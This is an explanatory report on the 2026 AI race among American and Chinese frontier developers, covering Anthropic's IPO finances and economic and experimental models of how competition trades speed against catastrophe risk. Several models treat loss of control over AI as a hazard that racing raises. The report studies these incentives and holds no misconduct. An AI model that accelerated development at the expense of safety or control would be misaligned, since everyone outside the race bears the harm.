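# The AI race in 2026: competition among frontier developers and between the United States and China

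## Who is competing, and for what

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence. A small number of companies, most of them American, are competing, and the governments of the United States and China treat the outcome as a matter of national power. The companies compete over general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text, code and images and can then answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. A *frontier developer* is a company whose models are at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far.

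Frontier developers depend on *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Several say they are working towards *AGI* (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and there is no agreed test for whether a company has achieved AGI.

### The American developers

In late 2026 the strongest commercially available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI started the commercial race with its chatbot ChatGPT. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both formerly of OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with a group of former OpenAI researchers, emphasizing safety and business customers, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Business products reportedly bring in around 80% of Anthropic's revenue. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini have far more users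 than Anthropic's Claude, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic confidentially files for US IPO at near-trillion-dollar valuation*, and Anthropic's growth has come largely from tools that write code.

Google developed much of the technology behind today's language models but started late. The technology columnist Siegler (2026) writes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google stumbled, got back into the race, led it by some measures, and had slipped again by August. The American companies xAI and Meta are also competing. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for Llama, a family of models that it let others download. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that all five developers and the chip designer Nvidia signed a one-page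 safety accord at the White House in September.

Any ranking within this group goes out of date quickly. At the start of June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that the lead could be fleeting. By mid-August both Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back or were still doing so, and Siegler compared the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. The slowdown was brief, and on September 29 OpenAI used its developer conference to launch several products meant to work more independently, including a personal assistant. A month later the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that Anthropic had been through a difficult period. People had disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, he wrote, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected Anthropic's growth to pick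 up again before the end of the year.

### The Chinese developers

The Chinese developers mentioned most often are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, is by far the largest, and the other four are much younger. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) said these companies' best models trail the American ones by several months or more.

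Many Chinese developers release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run. Most leading American models are available only through subscriptions or paid connections to the developer's servers. The American approach earns much more money directly, but the Chinese approach attracts users who want to keep costs down. Chan told the committee that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and that Qwen had overtaken Llama in popularity. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen.

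### Why leading is supposed to pay

The companies compete for customers, investors, researchers, compute and government contracts, and success in one helps with the others. A better model attracts customers, and their payments reassure investors, who fund the compute and researchers for the next model. The US government is a customer as well as a regulator. In September the White House launched America.gov, an AI-powered portal to federal services.

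A *first-mover advantage* is the extra gain from reaching a capability first. Investors applied the same idea to raising money. When Anthropic filed confidentially for a share listing in June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the benefit of listing first as faster access to chips, data centres and talent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, saw a great advantage in going early because he expected SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic together to need enough capital to disrupt the markets.

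A larger prize may come later from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If it works well, a small lead could grow, because the company with the best model would also have the best researcher. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus for potential shareholders, the company makes self-improvement the core of its business plan and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to "close the loop". The claim shows that one of the front-runners plans its business around the possibility, but it doesn't prove that self-improvement will arrive or will favour the leader, since a prospectus is partly a sales document and partly a list of risks.

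The leading developer may not take the whole market. Axios thought a winner-take-all outcome unlikely because big investors will hold shares in all the main companies, and noted that some business customers were already looking for cheaper models. The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said publicly that they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. As Siegler points out, each company is a large investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it profits whichever is ahead, and each still has teams trying to build its own frontier models.

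If being first brings an advantage and caution takes time, competition can become a *race to the bottom*, in which each competitor lowers its safety standards because it expects the others to do so. The same reasoning can apply to countries and their laws. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that tighter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster.

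### The money

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has listed its shares. It filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds at about $93.5 billion, with shares priced at $83. It was the largest share offering in history, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

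The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), compared with $965 billion in a private funding round in May. Investors disagree about what the company is worth. On the first day of trading, the share price briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion. The following week the shares fell to $73.85, below the offer price, and on November 30 they closed at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

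Seven companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the offer price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. All seven make chips or parts for them, or rent out data centres, so some of that money will probably return to them as orders. Google also competes directly with Anthropic. The shares they bought carry no votes. Ordinary shareholders can vote, but their influence is limited. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint a majority of the board.

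Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders their first proper look at a frontier developer's accounts, which Tully (2026) analyzes in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier. Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for those six months, nearly all of it from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which had risen with the company's value. Without that and several other non-cash items, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion. Each dollar spent on compute brought in less than 70 cents of sales in the last quarter of 2025 and a little over two dollars in the second quarter of 2026.

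Anthropic's future bills are much larger. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts for computing capacity and equipment, with suppliers including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. At the third quarter's revenue of $16.8 billion, the part Anthropic cannot cancel equals more than six years of sales. The contracts presumably run for years, and sales were still growing fast, by 45% in that quarter alone, though this counted as a disappointment. Still, Anthropic has to keep growing to meet fixed obligations this large, which gives it a reason to keep releasing models whatever its rivals do.

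OpenAI's finances are known less fully. Its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, with close to half of all costs going to Microsoft. By October 2026, revenue was nearing $70 billion, according to *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026). If that is an annual rate, as such figures usually are, OpenAI's revenue was then about the same as Anthropic's, whose third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67 billion.

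OpenAI has postponed its own stock market listing, citing safety decisions among its reasons, and has raised private money instead. It first sought at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, then settled for a round of up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, links the reduction to a heavy sell-off in AI shares and concern about the industry's spending. OpenAI had raised $15 billion of the round by November 12, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In October, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that the listing was now expected in 2027.

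Chinese AI companies spend far less than their American rivals. Chan told Congress that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, or about $160 billion each on average. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is about a ninth of the American average. Chinese startups have far less money than Alibaba. American export controls also keep the best chips from Chinese buyers, so Chinese companies cannot catch up just by spending more. China does have an advantage in electricity, having added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American developers warn that power shortages are holding up their data centres.

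### Three contests under one word

People use "race" for competition between companies, between states and between armed forces. These contests overlap but have different prizes, and a lead in one does not carry over to the others.

Companies compete for revenue and capital, and a company drops out when it can no longer pay to develop its next model. Most of the rivalry described so far is of this kind, and much of it is between American companies with offices in the same city. Whether Anthropic or OpenAI went public first, for example, has little to do with China.

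States compete for economic weight and security, but the American and Chinese governments measure success differently, and which country is ahead depends on the measure. Chan argues that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and AGI. In his account, Chinese policymakers instead want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and Chinese industry as a whole is running "several different AI races", in model efficiency, adoption and machines that act in the physical world. The Chinese company Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state investment fund. American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but may struggle to manufacture on China's scale.

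Armed forces compete to use AI for defence and attack before a possible opponent does. China's military and security agencies have long worked on both, and the United States restricts the technology that reaches companies with links to the Chinese military. A frontier model is useful to armed forces only if they can obtain and adapt it, which a private developer may not allow. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails, which limit what its models will do. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. The government was penalising one of the country's own leading developers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single national race against China.

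## Why rivals go faster than they would together: the economic models

Each frontier developer has reasons to want to be first, but that alone doesn't show that the industry goes faster than its members would like. To test whether it does, economists use models to compare the pace rivals choose separately with the pace they would choose together.

### From patent races to AI races

In a patent race, several firms spend money on research and the first to succeed takes the prize. A firm that speeds up improves its own chances partly by reducing everyone else's, so rivals can spend more on speed than a single owner of all the firms would. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, trace this work back to 1979. In the early models, each firm chose its research effort once. From 1983, economists let firms watch each other's progress and respond, so a firm that fell behind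 could overtake the leader or become discouraged. Models of AI races add the risk of a disaster that hurts winners and losers alike.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early and much-cited model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance assigns each team a capability between zero and a maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk in the model, because the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

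Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the *enmity* between them, so at an enmity of 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, the safety level is

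safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the risk is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

More information usually raises the risk. In the same two-team case, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind can't take many without risking its lead. More teams usually add risk too, but they make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and a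 weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

The model does not represent the passage of time. Teams choose once, and nobody learns anything about safety during the race. The model can show the direction of a factor's effect, but not how many months rivalry cuts from AI development.

### Compute, danger and the value of a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a race among three identical developers, each with its own models and compute. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between these two points the takeoff period.

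A developer can use its compute for serving customers, capability research (which makes stronger models) or safety research. At full speed, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Gan holds the safety share at 5%, so a developer that slows down moves compute from capability research to customers.

In the model, total compute doubles every six months whatever the developers decide. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. But better AI systems help with research, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. At full speed, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

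These assumptions give a formula for the arrival date. If full speed means a research share of 50% and 18 months, a developer that puts x% of its compute into research arrives after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If a developer halves its research share from 50% to 25%, the square root is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 3.586 and T is 22.1 months. Halving the share adds only about four months because the slower developer reaches every later stage with more chips. To take 36 months, twice as long as with a 50% share, the developer would have to cut its research share to about 3.4%.

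The danger in the model is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Gan measures it as a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe arrives each month if it hasn't happened yet, and divides it into two parts. *State hazard* comes from the models already in use. It is higher for more capable models and adds up month by month for as long as they run. *Step hazard* comes from training something stronger, since nobody can be sure beforehand how the new model will behave, and it adds up with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both:

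hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. Gan sets this probability at 75% for full speed, which makes H about 1.39.

Slowing down therefore lets developers reach each stage with more safety knowledge, but they spend longer there with dangerous models in use. At full speed, one more month of delay lowers the total hazard by about 0.108 through added knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure. The net reduction is about 0.083, or 8.3% a month in Gan's terms, which he calls the value of a month.

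The model's case for slowing down depends on safety researchers learning something in the extra time. If they learned nothing, delay would only lengthen the exposure, and neither racing developers nor a group acting together would want to slow down. Anyone who doubts that more time produces better safety research therefore has reason to reject the model's conclusion without disputing its assumptions about competition.

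### The two forces

Two forces make developers in Gan's model go faster separately than they would together. One is what he calls the *hazard externality*, the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore does not count. A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the business of all three, but each weighs only its own loss, a third of the total, when deciding how much danger to add.

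The other force is the contest for commercial leadership. Half of the value at stake goes to a single developer, and arriving earlier improves the odds of winning it. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. The developers as a group gain nothing from racing for this prize, because one of them wins it however fast they go.

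Gan compares what a month of delay has to achieve before each party will accept it. A group that chose one pace for all its members would lose only the interest on a month's wait, which he sets at 0.25% (3% a year). A developer racing alone requires

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly interest rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds, and π the prize's share of the total value. With three developers that is 3 × 0.25% for interest and the hazard externality, plus 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 for the contest, or about 8.3%. A racing developer therefore wants 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the group would.

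The effects on speed and risk are large.

| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Separate choices, but no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
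| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Racing takes 18 months and a common rule takes 69, but that rule almost stops capability research. If governments or investors would tolerate only a year's delay, the best common rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, which is much lower than 75% but still far from safe.

Which force matters more depends on the order in which Gan removes them. The risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. If he removes the contest first, the risk drops from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If he first makes developers count all the danger they add, the risk drops to 33%, and removing the contest closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of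 the danger it adds also gives the prize three times as much weight relative to that danger, and this combined effect is counted under whichever force is removed first.

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The risk under a common rule is then 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if he removes it first and 20% if he removes it second, an average of 44%. So the contest is the larger cause when the danger is very high, and the hazard externality is somewhat larger when the danger is lower.

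### More developers, open research and one company's restraint

In Gan's model, adding competitors makes the race faster. Two developers would put 11% of their compute into capability research and take nearly 28 months, with a 53% risk. Four or five would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and take under 15 months, with an 81% risk. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at any given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

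Open research has the opposite effect, at least in an ideal form. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance all developers equally, so each would face the full danger it added. Gan finds that developers would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real openness falls well short of this. Companies publish late, keep some research private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. A company that releases an open-weight model after months of private work keeps most of its head start.

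One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. If one of the three developers cuts its research to the common-rule level of 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which achieves about 27% of the improvement that a rule binding all three would bring. Milder restraint achieves a similar share, since a developer that cuts to 10% alone brings 30% of the benefit of a shared 10% rule.

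Extra safety work lowers risk, but developers offset some of the benefit by going faster. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of compute, the racing developers put the other 75% into capability research, leaving nothing for customers. The risk then falls only to 53.6%, whereas the same safety share would lower it to 4.1% under a common rule. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September, which sets no limit on speed, to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race.

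### Assumed inputs, and where the model stops fitting

The 18 months in the headline comparison is an input to the model. So are the 75% probability, the three developers and the estimate that strict safety reviews would cut the risk to 40%, all of which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes the growth of compute, the equal split between state and step hazard, the interest rate and the size of the prize. He then sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers put 50% of their compute into research. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive to win would have to be for today's developers to race this hard, and how much a common rule would then slow them. It can't show that they are racing this hard.

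No strength of contest produces the 50% share if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. Dangerous months are then so harmful that hurrying through them becomes attractive in itself, and developers do better by either going much faster or almost stopping. This is a practical problem because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength and shortens the period to 9 or 12 months, developers go at maximum speed, and removing the contest still closes over 90% of the gap.

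The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because the interest on waiting and the hazard externality then push developers past 50% even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5 to 10%, according to Gan. Those surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future, so they don't establish whether the probability at full speed is below 11.8%. But someone who applies the researchers' figures unadjusted can't use this model to attribute the race to the contest.

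The common rule maximizes the developers' joint profit and leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Counting that harm would favour going even slower. But Gan also leaves out what customers gain from getting better models sooner, and he assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. Each developer in his model picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so none can respond to what a rival does.

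### When rivals hold back without a rule

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can respond by changing speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety, meaning both research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a steady pace. Neither firm risks disaster while the more advanced one stays at or below the safety threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both face a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

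Whether the firms race depends on how large that risk is compared with the profit from getting ahead. At low risk, both race, and no promise of *pacing* (deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, here to match safety) can last. At high risk, they won't both race indefinitely, because the leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

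The middle case is the most interesting for policy. In one numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, two evenly matched firms would each earn about 16% more by pacing together than by racing. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing too. That loss is small, but it is enough to keep both firms racing when neither expects the other to slow down. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster or firms are more patient.

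Secrecy makes pacing harder. Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not see a breach until months later. By then the firm that broke the arrangement has a lead the other can't close. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if breaches are detected soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside companies and report on unreleased models, as the research organization METR has begun to do.

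This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more information raises the risk. In their model, rivals decide only once, so a leader who sees a close competitor can respond only by cutting safety. In the newer model, firms make repeated decisions and can respond when they see a rival speed up, which gives the rival a reason not to try. Frontier developers also make decisions repeatedly and watch each other's releases closely, so the newer model is closer to their situation.

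But better monitoring doesn't always help. In a companion model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that each firm suspects its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is very low, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop, so neither stops first. Stopping immediately makes sense again only once detection is fast enough.

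### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model an industry whose fixed resources are divided among a varying number of firms. Each firm splits its money and talent between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Gan's model gives every new developer its own compute, and the older model leaves compute out, but adding developers has the same general effect in all three models, apart from the exception that Armstrong and colleagues found.

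Beyond a certain number of firms, the average outcome of reaching AGI is worse for them than not reaching it, but they still race. Dziuda explains, in a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a starker result, in which the size of the danger doesn't affect anyone's decision to wait or deploy. Those who come second are ruined in any case, so even a slim chance of surviving as the winner is better.

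That seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which enough danger makes endless racing unprofitable. The difference depends on what a developer gains by holding back. In their model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger for a while, and a firm that comes second still has a business. If slowing down only lets somebody else develop the same dangerous technology, or if second place is worth nothing, more danger does not deter racing. The commercial evidence so far suggests that developers can survive coming second, since several have lost the lead and kept their customers and investors. It is weak evidence about a race for AI that could dominate all rivals.

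The models also disagree about leading by example. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a company that convincingly commits to going slowly makes its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals at the baseline numbers. They slow down if the prize is larger than he assumes and speed up if it is smaller. Large acts of restraint do slow them, but only partly. A company's promise to hold back can therefore slow its rivals in both models, but nobody has measured the prize well enough to say by how much.

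Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to lower the risk, but when there are many, the risk rises. Limits on compute are therefore a poor remedy when there are few firms. UChicago Harris reports that the researchers see a case for limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. They also see merit in a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed. Limiting the number of competitors is in tension with competition law, which usually treats fewer firms as the problem.

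### Why competition might slow the race or make it safer

Competition can also reduce innovation. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2005 that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) summarizes the finding this way: competition encourages firms that are neck and neck and discourages those that have fallen behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) cite the same result in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, although the people in their simulated race took more risks when they were behind. Gan's model has three identical developers, so it cannot show a laggard giving up. The leading American developers are close together, so Aghion's finding also predicts a faster race among them. The discouraging effect is more relevant to smaller companies, which may leave the frontier altogether.

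A monopolist might also have more reason to push ahead, because it would keep more of what a better model earns. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, finds that competition can reduce a developer's return from each gain in capability, and that a dominant developer has stronger incentives to expand its compute. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite result in *Racing to Ruin*, where two rivals always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. But they assume that a rival's progress never weakens a firm's own incentive to advance. Whether that holds for AI depends on how customers respond to a better rival, which may make a firm's next improvement essential or leave too little profit to pay for it.

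Sales data give some support to both possibilities. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can easily switch between AI models. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks, and newer models from other companies took four fifths of what it lost. A developer that stops improving its models loses its position quickly, as the race models suppose, but a lead this brief is also worth less. The skills and technology a developer carries into its next models last longer, losing about half their value in 12 to 17 months by the paper's estimates. The data leave out chatbot subscribers and large companies with long contracts, and those companies probably switch more slowly.

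Zhang and colleagues conclude that the race involves too little investment. Developers take revenue from one another, which is wasteful for society, but that revenue is only three quarters as large as the benefit buyers receive without paying for it. The calculation covers ordinary market gains and losses but not catastrophe, so it doesn't refute Gan. It does show that his common rule would make buyers wait years for improvements that are worth more to them than they pay.

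Customers can also reward safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing companies, such as travel agencies with chatbots, that buy access to the same AI model. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice damages the agency's reputation and raises its costs. Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit, because each hopes to win business from the others. The developer of the underlying model may spend too little, since it can't charge for the full benefit of making the model safer. The analysis covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

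Catastrophes are different because many of the victims are not customers, and changing suppliers after a loss of control would be too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer that delays a release for testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. This is the same hazard externality, extended to people with no stake in the industry.

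The law could make developers pay for more of the danger they create. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability deters unsafe deployment even when the danger is existential, because it makes deploying more expensive before anything goes wrong. But a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns, so beyond that point a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that markets and liability together work fairly well for faulty products and small risks but give companies too little reason to guard against catastrophes. Trout proposes that governments require the main developers to insure against catastrophic losses through a specialized insurer, which would have a reason to check their precautions because its own money would be at stake. Trout works for a company that insures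 AI risks, though it didn't fund the research.

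## How people behave in simulated races

The economic models assume that developers work out the best response to their rivals and follow it. Real people may be more careful or more reckless. Researchers have tested this by putting volunteers in simulated races, some played for small sums of money and others as role-play.

### A race between two volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han paired strangers online and asked each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same moment between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Each choice also paid a small amount straight away, in units worth 2 pence:

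| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player an extra 1.4 units, about 3 pence, whatever the rival did. Every race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, or £2, and tied players got 50 each.

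Players risked a penalty for unsafe choices only at the end of the race, and only if they won or tied. The penalty was a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race kept the small payments, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

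The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round on.

### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates were almost the same, at 56.4% and 55.8%. They also expected people's general taste for risk to affect their choices. To measure it, they had each participant pick one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. These picks did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

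The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for who took part and for the influence of paired players on each other. The adjustment is important because 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The evidence that the level of risk changed behaviour is therefore weak.

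At the higher risk levels, players would have done better by choosing Safe, but only if both did. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, compared with 61 for two who always chose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. But a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect 5.4 units, less than they could expect from also choosing Unsafe, even at 90%.

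### Copying a rival and falling behind

The positive findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the planned tests had failed. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In the fullest regression, its coefficient is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of Unsafe play by about 1.8. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. (This applies to players who had themselves just chosen Safe.)

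The preregistered type of regression gives each pair its own baseline level of risk-taking. In that regression, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (an odds ratio of 1.3), and its p-value of 0.057 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Part of the larger figure may therefore come from some pairs taking more risks than others throughout.

The effect of falling behind, which gave the study its title, is even less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first move, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). In simpler regressions that assume a lead has the same effect whatever the players just chose, leaders chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly.

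The design makes this effect hard to isolate. Both players make the same number of moves, so the one in front is always the one who has chosen Unsafe more often. Habitual risk-takers end up leading, and their habits can hide whether being ahead makes players more cautious. People who opened with Unsafe tended to choose it again later, which suggests that such habits exist, although this result also falls just short of significance in the fullest regression.

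### Which strategies would spread

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model, in which simulated players tend to imitate whoever earns more. The model has four strategies: Always Safe, Always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier that opens with Unsafe at 60%, and the copier that opens with Safe at 90%. Always Safe never lasts, because a rival can play Unsafe once, then copy its Safe moves and win by half a step at very little risk.

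The model in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) predicts Unsafe play 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of the time at the three risk levels when imitation is strong. Real participants' choices varied far less across these levels. The model comes close to their behaviour only when imitation is weak and players often switch strategy at random. The model shows that copying a rival can be a sensible way to play, but it is a poor guide to how much risk people accept.

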